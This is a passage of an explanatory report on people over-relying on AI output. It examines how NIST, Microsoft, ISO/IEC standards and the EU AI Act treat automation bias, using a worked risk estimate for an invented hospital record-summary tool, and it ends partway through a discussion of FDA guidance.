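| 1.1 Users and expectations | 4 | 0 |
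| 2.2 Knowledge limits, use and oversight | 2 | 2 |
| 3.2 Costs of errors | 0 | — |
| 3.4 Operator proficiency | 6 | 3 |
| 3.5 Human oversight | 0 | — |
| 5.1 Likelihood and size of impacts | 6 | 2 |

Map 2.2 is the clearest case. In the framework, it covers what a system does not know and how people will oversee it, but both of the profile's actions for it concern data sources, outside networks and provenance. A developer who carried out both would still be unable to tell a doctor which kinds of record the tool summarises badly.

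Some provenance work does help with reliance. If the summary tool records which document each statement came from, it can link each statement to its source. A doctor still has to open the link, but can then check the statement in seconds.

NIST says the suggested actions mainly address governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure because the public working group that informed the profile limited itself to those subjects. NIST also left out speculative risks from future systems, and it may later add Map items that the profile skips. It encourages organisations to apply the original framework and Playbook to generative AI too. Developers should therefore still consider the costs of errors and human oversight, even though those rows in the table are empty and the profile offers no advice on either that is specific to generative AI.

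### No measure of accepted errors

A second complaint is that the profile sets no metric or threshold for how often people accept wrong output. This one is correct, because none of the profile's actions involves calculating that rate or defines a level at which it becomes too high.

The closest action on thresholds, GV-1.3-002, suggests that organisations set minimum performance levels as a condition for deployment. Another, MG-3.2-009, suggests retraining or retiring models that perform outside defined limits. Both let the organisation choose the numbers, and NIST tags neither with Human-AI Configuration. A developer could follow them by requiring that no more than 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, without measuring how many of those errors doctors catch. Retraining might not help doctors catch more of them, since people may check a better model less.

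MS-4.2-004 comes nearest to tracking reliance. It suggests monitoring cases in which human operators override the AI, and then evaluating whether the overrides have to do with provenance. Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. Imagine two hospitals that each receive 1,000 summaries, of which 40 are wrong, and whose doctors each reject 30:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries rejected | 30 | 30 |
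| Rejected summaries that were wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong summaries accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Correct summaries rejected | 0 | 20 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 3 percent, but doctors at Hospital B accept three times as many wrong summaries and reject 20 good ones. To tell the hospitals apart, somebody has to find out which summaries were wrong.

NIST has a good reason not to set a universal threshold for how often people accept wrong outputs, since the tolerable rate depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and how many answers are wrong. The Playbook instead suggests that each organisation identify the maximum risk it will tolerate, above which it will not deploy the system. NIST could still have recommended measuring the share of wrong outputs that people accept, because that metric means the same thing in every setting.

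The profile does describe methods that could produce the figure. Its appendix recommends field tests, including randomised experiments, of how people use AI-generated information and what they do next, and notes that large tests can estimate how likely a risk is in real use. MS-3.3-002 similarly suggests studying how users may act on the information they see. A developer who included some wrong outputs in such a study would have most of the data needed to calculate an acceptance rate.

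### Recording what nobody has measured

The framework asks developers to document the risk of over-reliance even if they do not measure it. Measure 1.1 asks organisations to document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure. MS-1.1-009 in the profile extends this to all generative AI risks that cannot be measured quantitatively, and asks organisations to explain why they cannot be.

For the summary tool, an entry might read: "We do not know how often doctors accept wrong summaries, because hospitals do not share the finished notes with us." This is more useful than omitting the entry, because a hospital that reads it learns that nobody has checked and that the hospital itself has the missing data.

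The rule is also easy to satisfy. NIST accepts limited resources as an explanation, so a developer could write "too expensive" every year and remain within the guidance. MS-1.1-009 also lacks the Human-AI Configuration tag, even though it applies to every risk in the profile. And an internal record does nothing for a hospital that never receives it. (NIST's 2026 draft templates for public documentation come up in a later section.)

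### The revision in progress

As of December 2026, the 2023 text is still the current version of the framework. NIST says it is revising the framework but gives no publication date. The Playbook will change only after the framework does. NIST originally expected to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028. It said that minor revisions would be numbered 1.1 and so on, while a major revision would change the first digit.

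In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The six Map items on reliance mention none of these, although Map 1.1 refers to impacts on "the planet".

In Govern 3.2, NIST asks organisations to set policies defining roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight. Map 3.5 depends on these policies. Govern 3.2 is at greater risk of deletion because NIST placed it in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If the revision deletes that whole category, Govern 3.2 will go too unless NIST moves it.

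The instruction names the 2023 framework, not the generative AI profile, which discusses misinformation at some length, partly as a result of confabulation. Alongside the revision, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST's general page on AI now has a new title, and its *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. Developers who cite items such as Map 3.5 in their records should also note the version, because the numbering may change.

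## How a product team assesses and records the risk

NIST largely leaves developers to decide how to look for over-reliance in their own products. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025), written for product teams, is more specific. Its first half lists questions for identifying the risk and suggests methods for answering them. The second half, covered in a later section, sets out three design goals for reducing the risk.

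The framework is for products whose output is grounded in a reliable data source, such as a specialist database or web search results. A tool that summarises patient records qualifies, because a reviewer can compare each summary with the record. ChatGPT's answers to Schwartz would fall outside the framework because they did not come from a database of real cases. Even a faithful summary can still be dangerous if its source is out of date, for example if nobody has updated a patient's allergy list for years.

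Microsoft defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete output. This definition does not cover delegating a decision that AI should not make, although Microsoft does warn in the second half of the framework that the risk is higher when an AI can act before the user can review what it will do. A team building a product that can act this way would have to add its own questions about which decisions to hand over.

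### Mistakes, impact and users

A team first lists the types of mistakes the AI can make, which may include false information, missing information and correct answers to a question the user did not ask. The summary tool might give the wrong dose, leave out an allergy, or describe a knee operation to a doctor who wanted the patient's heart history. The types matter because people notice them at different rates. A doctor may notice that a dose looks wrong but miss an omitted allergy because nothing on the screen looks out of place.

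The team then estimates how often mistakes occur and how easily users can detect them. Microsoft notes that rare mistakes may be harder for users to detect and can still have a high impact.

Microsoft suggests systematic measurement, red teaming and user feedback for all of these questions. Measuring a representative sample of summaries gives an error rate. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can reveal new types of mistake but gives little information about how common they are. User feedback covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it is a poor guide to over-reliance. A team can learn more about how easily users detect mistakes by watching them work with summaries that contain known errors.

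The suggested next step is an impact assessment, in which the team describes what happens when users accept a mistake and how this varies between uses and between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. For example, a missing allergy matters far more in a summary used before surgery than in one for the billing department. Microsoft's examples of impact include threats to physical safety, lost productivity, and users abandoning the product. A team should record these separately, since abandonment is mainly a loss to the developer.

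Finally, the team considers how the risk differs between groups of users. According to Microsoft, the risk is higher for people who know little about AI, lack expertise in the subject, are new to the task or have high overall trust in AI. Microsoft's examples don't include time pressure, so a team working with hospitals would need to add it.

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose temporary doctors receive a quarter of the summaries and accept 90 percent of the wrong ones, while permanent staff accept 50 percent. The average acceptance rate is 60 percent, but temporary doctors account for more than a third of the accepted errors. Microsoft suggests reviewing existing research and surveying users. A survey can show how many users are new to their jobs, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat wrong output, because people's attitudes to AI are only loosely linked to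 how much they rely on it.

Microsoft also recommends imagining the news headline that over-reliance on the product might produce. Its example is "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data". For the summary tool, it could be "Patient Dies After AI Summary Leaves Out Penicillin Allergy". This makes a team think of a particular victim, mistake and consequence. However, it favours dramatic harms over common ones. Thousands of unnecessary blood tests would be unlikely to make headlines, so the exercise is better for finding harms than for ranking them.

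The team then documents the level of risk. In Microsoft's example, the risk is "high" because missing information could lead to costly business decisions and the users are new to both AI and their jobs. These reasons are sensible, but the team can't tell from the label alone whether the next version of the product is safer.

### What teams have to write down

The framework offers advice, while Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for the company's own products. Version 2 of the standard addresses automation bias in two places (Microsoft, 2024).

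Goal A5, on human oversight, applies to all of the company's AI systems. Teams must identify the people who will oversee a system and document the design elements that help them oversee it, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Goal T1 applies to systems meant to inform decisions by or about people. Teams building these systems must also document how the design discourages automation bias.

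Awareness is a low bar, since a doctor can know all about automation bias and still miss an allergy at four in the morning. Goal A5's testing requirements are more demanding. A team must define how it will evaluate whether people can carry out each oversight task in realistic conditions, set criteria for release, test a near-final version and document the results. For example, if "notice missing allergies" is an oversight task, the team must test whether doctors notice them. A team whose product misses its criteria can still go ahead, but it must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap.

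The test under Goal T1 is less useful here, because it measures whether people can interpret the system's output reasonably well. A doctor could interpret every sentence of a summary correctly without realising that a sentence was missing.

These details may have changed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company "re-engineered" the Standard this year. The new version includes requirements for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

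Organisations outside Microsoft can use ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, an international standard published in May 2025. It gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. The assessment covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its setting, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

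In the standard's final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) defined foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour by intended users. Over-reliance often fits this definition, depending on what the developer intended. If the intended use is "doctors read the summary and check allergies against the record", then prescribing without checking is foreseeable misuse. If it is just "doctors read the summary", a doctor who misses an allergy has used the tool as intended, and the problem belongs under system failures. A team should therefore state in the intended use what it expects users to check.

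ISO/IEC 42005 makes recommendations, while the related standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that want to conform to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. It requires an organisation to assess the consequences of foreseeable misuse, keep the results, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. Designated managers must also approve any risk that remains once controls are in place.

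| Document | What the team writes down | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's over-reliance framework | The level of risk and its impact, based on mistakes, consequences and users | Advice |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2 | Who oversees the system, how the design helps them and discourages automation bias, the tests, release criteria and results, and a plan for any gap | Required within Microsoft |
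| ISO/IEC 42005 | Uses, setting, people affected, benefits, harms, failures, foreseeable misuse and countermeasures | Advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The results of an impact assessment that includes foreseeable misuse, and of a wider risk assessment | Required for conformity |

None of these documents requires a team to calculate how often users accept wrong output. Without that figure, a team can describe the harm in detail but has little basis for estimating how much of it will occur.

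### A calculation for an invented hospital tool

Suppose one hospital uses the summary tool. The tool and all of its figures are invented. The team counts harm as the number of times an accepted error changes a patient's treatment:

expected harm = outputs × error rate × acceptance rate of wrong output × chance that an accepted error changes treatment

The tool produces 10,000 summaries a month, and 2 percent of them are wrong. Doctors accept 60 percent of the wrong ones, and 10 percent of the accepted errors change treatment.

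10,000 × 2% × 60% × 10% = 12 cases a month

Doctors receive 200 wrong summaries, accept 120 of them and change treatment because of 12. Some of those 12 patients may come to no harm, while another may have a fatal allergic reaction, so the team still has to describe severity separately.

Breaking the same total down by type of mistake shows where the risk comes from:

| Type of mistake | Wrong summaries | Accepted | Accepted errors that change treatment | Cases |
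|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 80 | 72 (90%) | 12.5% | 9 |
| False information | 80 | 40 (50%) | 7.5% | 3 |
| Correct but not what the doctor needed | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 (60%) | 10% | 12 |

Missing information accounts for 40 percent of the mistakes and 75 percent of the cases. A team that focused on confabulation would prevent only three cases a month, even if it eliminated every false statement.

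### The risk-register entry

A risk register is a written list of risks, each with its likelihood, severity, owner and controls. The entry for the invented tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Doctors accept a wrong or incomplete summary and change a patient's treatment because of it. |
| Affected people | Patients, who never see the summaries. Those whose allergies appear only in scanned letters are at highest risk. |
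| Likelihood | About 12 cases a month, from 10,000 summaries. |
| Severity | From an unnecessary test to death. |
| Evidence | Reviewers found errors in 40 of 2,000 summaries. In a test, 20 doctors accepted 60 of 100 wrong summaries. Two senior doctors estimated that 10 percent of accepted errors would change treatment. |
| Uncertainty | The 10 percent figure is a judgement and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20 percent. No night staff took part in the test, and the doctors knew it was a test. |
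| Owner | The product lead, who can suspend the tool. |
| Controls | In place: links from each statement to the patient's record. Planned: an allergy list copied straight from the record, without AI. |
| Review trigger | Before any change of model or user group; when use passes 15,000 summaries a month; when more than 3 percent of a monthly sample is wrong; after any injury linked to a summary. Otherwise every six months. |

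The doctors in the test had the links to the record, so the estimate of 12 cases already includes the effect of that control. Lowering the estimate for the links would count their effect twice. The planned allergy list may reduce the number of cases, but the team should wait for a new test before lowering the estimate.

The owner needs the power to suspend the tool, because someone who can only report a risk cannot control it. The hospital would also need an owner for its side of the problem, since the developer cannot decide how many patients a doctor sees in a shift.

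The triggers for use and error rate each correspond to 18 cases a month, 50% more than the current estimate. The acceptance rate has no monthly trigger because the team cannot observe it without running another test. This is one reason to review the entry before changing the model, since the change could affect how carefully doctors check. ISO/IEC similarly recommended that organisations consider reassessment when a system's users, performance or operating environment change, and carry out any reassessment before making the change.

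### Measurements and guesses

The estimate of 12 cases combines some good measurements with one rough guess. The next table shows how much the total changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. The ranges for the error and acceptance rates are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated as if each summary were independent.

| Input | Basis | Range | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
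| Outputs | Usage logs | 10,000 | 12 |
| Error rate | 2,000 reviewed summaries | 1.5–2.7% | 9–16 |
| Acceptance rate of wrong output | 100 wrong summaries in a test | 50–69% | 10–14 |
| Chance that an accepted error changes treatment | Two doctors' judgement | 3–20% | 4–24 |

Teams can usually count past outputs exactly, although they may have to guess how quickly use will grow. They can also estimate the error rate well when a product is grounded in a reliable source, because reviewers can check the output against it. Checking may still take a long time, because a reviewer has to read the whole record to find missing information. At six minutes each, checking 2,000 summaries would take 200 hours.

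The acceptance rate is often a guess. Without a test, the invented team might have had to consider anything from 20 to 95 percent, or 4 to 19 cases a month. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the limited evidence on over-reliance to language models partly to a lack of valid ways to measure it. Even the range in the table is probably too narrow, because 20 doctors judging five wrong summaries each provide less information than 100 different doctors would. (How to run such a test is the subject of a later section.)

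The chance that an accepted error changes treatment is the hardest input for the developer to estimate, because the hospital has the treatment records. The hospital could estimate it by reviewing past cases, or by asking doctors who have not seen the AI's summary what they would have prescribed with and without the missing fact. It can't watch what happens after a doctor accepts a known error, because it would have to warn the doctor.

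If reviewers judged a sample of all errors, rather than only those that doctors accepted, the estimate would be too low. In the breakdown by type, 8 percent of all 200 errors would change treatment if accepted, compared with 10 percent of the errors that doctors accept, because doctors are more likely to miss the dangerous ones. Using 8 percent in the formula would give 9.6 cases instead of 12.

The team would probably improve its estimate more by arranging with the hospital to study past cases than by reviewing another 2,000 summaries, because it knows the error rate much more precisely than the effect on treatment.

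### Whether better models remove the problem

If over-reliance means accepting wrong output, there should be little of it with a model that is almost never wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues partly agree, writing that traditional cases of over-reliance would become increasingly rare with a hypothetical "superhuman" AI that seldom made mistakes.

The hospital example supports the claim up to a point. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 2 to 0.5 percent, and doctors respond by checking less, so that they accept 90 percent of wrong summaries instead of 60:

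10,000 × 0.5% × 90% × 10% = 4.5 cases a month

Harm falls by more than half even though the doctors have become worse at catching errors. Greater trust could not have cancelled the improvement, because even if the doctors accepted every error, there would be only five cases a month. With a starting acceptance rate of 60 percent, any model that cuts errors by more than 40 percent reduces harm, even if acceptance rises to 100 percent, provided the other inputs stay the same.

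The amount of use and the seriousness of errors may not stay the same after an upgrade. A better tool attracts more use, and if the hospital triples its use to 30,000 summaries a month, the total reaches 13.5 cases, more than before the upgrade. The remaining errors could also be more serious. If the new model mostly eliminated trivial mistakes, the chance that an accepted error changes treatment might rise from 10 to 27 percent, which would bring the total back to about 12 even if use didn't grow.

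Still, the rise from 12 cases to 13.5 does not necessarily mean that patients are worse off. Before the expansion, doctors read the other 20,000 records without the tool. If they made one treatment-changing mistake per 1,000 records, those records produced 20 cases a month in addition to the 12 from the old tool, and the total would have fallen from 32 to 13.5. If they made only one per 20,000 records, the total would have risen slightly, from 13 to 13.5. A team that wants to claim that its tool makes care safer therefore needs to know how often doctors make these mistakes without it.

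Ibrahim and colleagues also studied reported harm, using three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They counted an incident as over-reliance only when all three models agreed. Over-reliance incidents increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of all incidents, so improvements in AI over that decade did not end the problem. But the database does not record how many times people used AI without incident, so harm per use could still have fallen a lot.

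Their reply to the claim rests partly on the earlier point that better models make more convincing mistakes. They add that people will still have to oversee AI for legal and societal reasons, and conclude that measuring over-reliance becomes more important. There is good reason to expect more convincing mistakes to raise the acceptance rate, although the arithmetic shows that this alone need not increase harm. The error rate also gets harder to measure as it falls. At 0.5 percent, a review of 2,000 summaries would find about ten errors, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent.

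With the old model, there would have been 20 cases a month if doctors had accepted every summary, and their checking prevented eight of them. With the new model and 10,000 summaries, checking reduces the monthly total only from 5 to 4.5. The hospital might still list "doctors review every summary" as a control in its risk register, but that review would now prevent about one changed treatment every two months.

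## What deployers and users must be told

In the hospital example, the developer knew from its tests that doctors accept 60 percent of wrong summaries, but the hospital can't learn this from a risk register that the developer doesn't share. The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to pass on such information. It also specifies that people overseeing an AI system should be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet, and lawyers disagree about what they will require.

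### Which rules apply in December 2026

The Act's most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and asylum decisions. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and needs an outside assessment before sale. The summary tool would qualify under Annex I if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs this assessment. Schwartz's use of ChatGPT would not have qualified under either annex, because Annex III covers AI that helps judges research the law but not AI that helps a litigant's lawyer.

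The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | All developers and deployers | Already applies, with softer wording since July 2026 |
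| Transparency (Article 50) | Chatbots and some other systems | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | Regulated products, such as some medical software | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before its deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the summary tool goes on sale in July 2028, a private clinic could buy it in 2029 without most of the documents described below. Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would help doctors catch mistakes.

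The European Commission can also limit what the AI Act requires of the developer of a regulated product if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. It cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

The two rules that already apply do little about over-reliance. Article 4 used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they have to "take measures to support" it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A Paris law firm whose lawyers use a chatbot for research has this duty today, and a short course might satisfy it. The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. One of them is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless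 this is obvious, but Schwartz already knew he was using one.

### The developer's risk assessment

The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify the risks of using the system as intended, estimate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", add any risks that come to light after release, and adopt measures to manage the risks.

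artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces a definition of foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. As with ISO/IEC 42005, whether over-reliance counts as misuse depends on how the developer describes the intended use. The classification could have legal consequences because the list of steps requires measures against risks identified in intended use but mentions only estimating and evaluating the risks of misuse.

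But developers would be unwise to rely on that gap. A later paragraph of Article 9 requires them to design the system to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 14, human oversight should also guard against risks from foreseeable misuse.

Article 9 puts design first. The developer then adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the summary tool, the planned allergy list would therefore take priority over a line in the manual telling doctors to check for allergies.

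Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A developer can't fix a hospital's shortage of night doctors, for example. But it must consider the training and experience it can expect users to have and the setting in which they will likely use the tool, so it can't design the tool for rested doctors with plenty of time if it knows that most will be tired and rushed.

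The developer must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This goes further than NIST's voluntary profile, which only suggests minimum performance levels. But the Act and the profile both let the developer choose the metrics, so it could limit how many summaries are wrong without limiting how many wrong summaries doctors accept.

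### One file for the authorities, another for the hospital

The developer writes up the results twice. *Article 11* requires the developer to finish technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that carry out outside assessments. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

*Annex IV* lists what the file must contain. Much of it concerns hardware, training data and cybersecurity, but several items bear on reliance:

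- the assumptions behind the main design choices, including those about the people on whom the system will be used
- the system's limitations and its accuracy for particular groups
- an assessment of the human oversight measures that the system needs
- the test methods and metrics, with signed and dated reports
- a detailed description of the risk management process

A developer could assess on paper which measures the system needs. The item on testing may be more demanding, because it covers metrics for compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. An inspector could reasonably ask how the developer measured whether oversight works.

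The hospital gets instructions for use rather than this file, which is intended for other readers. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, circumstances that could reduce it, and known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

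For the summary tool, a useful passage might read: "About 8 in every 1,000 summaries leave out important information, most often allergies recorded only in scanned letters. In our test, doctors noticed one omission in ten. Check scanned letters before prescribing." The Act plainly requires developers to report accuracy, as the first sentence does, but it doesn't explicitly require them to report how people behave, as the second does. Still, a developer that knows its users miss nine omissions in ten arguably knows of a circumstance that endangers health, and would then have to disclose it.

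Under this reading, a developer that never runs the test has no such figure to disclose. The duty extends to *foreseeable* circumstances as well as known ones, so ignorance is not a complete defence. But "doctors may overlook omissions" is easier to write than "doctors overlooked 90 percent of them", and far less useful to a hospital deciding how many doctors to put on a shift.

### Oversight and the mention of automation bias

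*Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system.

They must also be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which would include a tool that summarises records for doctors. It requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer has some room to argue about how much it must do.

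The Act requires more than awareness for one type of system, which identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check whether two people did so, but whether the second person catches what the first one missed depends on how the review is organised, which a later section covers. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it considers two checks disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

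### What deployers owe in return

As the deployer, the hospital has its own duties under *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the support they need. If the hospital has reason to think that following the instructions could still make the tool dangerous, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

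Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias or specifically address workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the developer's oversight measures. A hospital could comply on paper by naming a trained doctor as overseer and giving them 80 summaries an hour to review, although the doctor would have a good argument that this isn't the "necessary support" the article requires.

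| What passes between them | Who provides it | Who receives it | What it could reveal about over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Authorities and notified bodies | Tests of oversight, assumptions about users, remaining risks |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Deployer | Where the system fails and what overseers should check |
| Reports of risks and serious incidents | Deployer | Developer and authorities | Cases where an accepted error did harm |
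| Notice of AI at work | Employer | Affected workers and their representatives | Only that the employer will use a high-risk system on them |
| Notice of AI-assisted decisions | Deployer of an Annex III system | People the decisions concern | Only that the deployer uses a high-risk system |

The table doesn't list the doctor as a reader of the instructions because the developer addresses them to the hospital. Under the Act, what the doctor learns depends on the hospital's training and on what the developer puts on the screen. Patients may learn even less. The duty to notify people about AI-assisted decisions covers only the uses in Annex III, so a job applicant would be told about a screening tool, but a patient would not be told about a summary tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Other laws may still require the hospital to tell the patient.

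### Can anyone enforce a duty of awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. One of several problems they find with it is that the explicit duty of awareness falls only on the developer, even though the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which all affect automation bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty because the training that Article 26 requires ought to cover automation bias. This is plausible, but the Act doesn't say so.

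Their next objection is that automation bias is hard to prove. Courts often decide what was in somebody's mind, such as whether a killing was intentional, but a single bad decision seldom reveals automation bias. If a doctor misses an allergy that the summary left out, the doctor may have trusted the tool too much, or the record may have been so badly organised that the doctor would have misread it anyway. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing many decisions made with and without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting an oversight process for a court would usually cost too much.

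They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine overseers' training and the time stamps on their decisions. If a doctor approved 60 summaries in five minutes, an expert could say with some confidence that the doctor had not compared them with the records. This would show that the conditions favoured over-reliance, but it would not prove that the doctor missed a particular allergy because of it.

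In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a developer sets a fairness threshold that requires women's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of men's. The system recommends three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The human overseer sees this and approves the list anyway. That might be over-reliance or a sensible judgement that the numbers are too small to mean much, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the developer's threshold, and courts have traditionally relied more on context than on statistics. An allergy omitted from a summary is much easier to judge, so this objection is weaker for systems that summarise facts than for those that rank people.

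Laux and Ruschemeier argue that developers can't satisfy Article 14 just by posting a notice such as "Beware of automation bias," though some developers may read it that way. The article requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, so they argue that developers must adopt measures that make automation bias less likely and check whether those measures work. They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research, so that developers have to keep up with it. They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

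This is the best reply to the complaint about proof, and it is stronger than they make it sound. An authority can find that a product fails Article 14 without proving what went on in one doctor's head. It can ask the developer for the results of a test in which doctors reviewed summaries with known errors. The hypothetical test in the previous section used 20 doctors and 100 wrong summaries, which would be a modest expense for a company that wants to sell medical software. If doctors accepted 90 percent of the omissions and the developer responded only with a warning, the authority would have good evidence that oversight was not effective, even if the doctors could define automation bias.

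The reply depends on reading "effectively" as a standard for the whole article. A developer could answer that lawmakers chose "remain aware" deliberately and would have written "avoid" if they had meant it. Courts will have little chance to settle the point before the duties apply. The outcome matters a great deal in practice because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that instructions and training don't prevent the bias.

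### Too much suspicion

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection. The Act contains a warning against accepting output too readily but none against rejecting it too readily, so developers may be legally safest with a product that makes users suspicious of all its output. That suspicion would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

In the hospital example, 9,800 of the 10,000 monthly summaries are correct. If a stern warning led doctors to reject 5 percent of those, they would reread 490 records unnecessarily, which would take about 82 hours a month at ten minutes each. That time might be well spent if the warning also prevented several of the 12 monthly treatment changes, but a developer that measured only how often doctors accepted wrong summaries would miss the extra work.

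Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have made this choice on purpose, preferring human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines. That preference is reasonable in an asylum case, where people may care who decides as well as what the decision is. It is less attractive in medicine, where a patient harmed because a doctor ignored a correct warning gains nothing from the doctor's independence.

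### Systems that escape the rules

A system in one of the Annex III areas can avoid the high-risk label if its developer concludes that it poses no significant risk. One ground for this conclusion is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias undermines this reasoning, since a system meant only to support a decision may end up determining it.

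A tool might compare a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's past grading and flag the unusual ones. The developer says the teacher stays in charge, but if teachers change nearly every flagged grade to match the past pattern, the tool is setting those grades. The developer may still have classified it as low-risk before anyone observed a teacher using it. No authority has to approve that classification first, and Article 14, with its warning about automation bias, doesn't apply to a tool classified this way.

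Data protection law might fill part of the gap. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and companies often respond by adding a person at the end. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions. A bank whose staff almost never depart from the score should therefore not assume that their involvement satisfies data protection law.

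### Whether the overseer takes the blame

A duty of awareness could also shift responsibility onto the person doing the overseeing, a worry that Laux and Ruschemeier do not raise. If a patient dies after a doctor signs a wrong prescription, the developer can produce the warning it displayed, and the hospital can produce a certificate showing that the doctor attended a course on automation bias. The doctor's only record is the signed prescription. More thorough documentation of the warnings by both organisations makes the doctor appear more careless.

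The Act gives them little support for this, because none of the five articles places a duty on the individual overseer. Article 14 requires the developer to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the hospital to provide authority and support as well as training. If the doctor had 45 seconds per patient, the certificate would be evidence against the hospital, because it shows that managers knew about the bias and kept the schedule anyway.

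But courts decide who pays compensation under medical negligence law, and professional regulators decide whether a doctor loses a licence; these articles settle neither question. Both courts and regulators may well ask whether a reasonable doctor who had received the warning would have checked. A hospital that wants to treat its staff fairly could write down how long a proper check takes and schedule enough time for it. The record would also help the doctor if the hospital later failed to provide that time.

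### The FDA looks at whether a doctor can check

US law on medical software takes up the issue at an earlier stage, when deciding whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product as a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its current guidance on the exclusion. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains, the guidance interprets four criteria in the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

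1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from certain diagnostic equipment.
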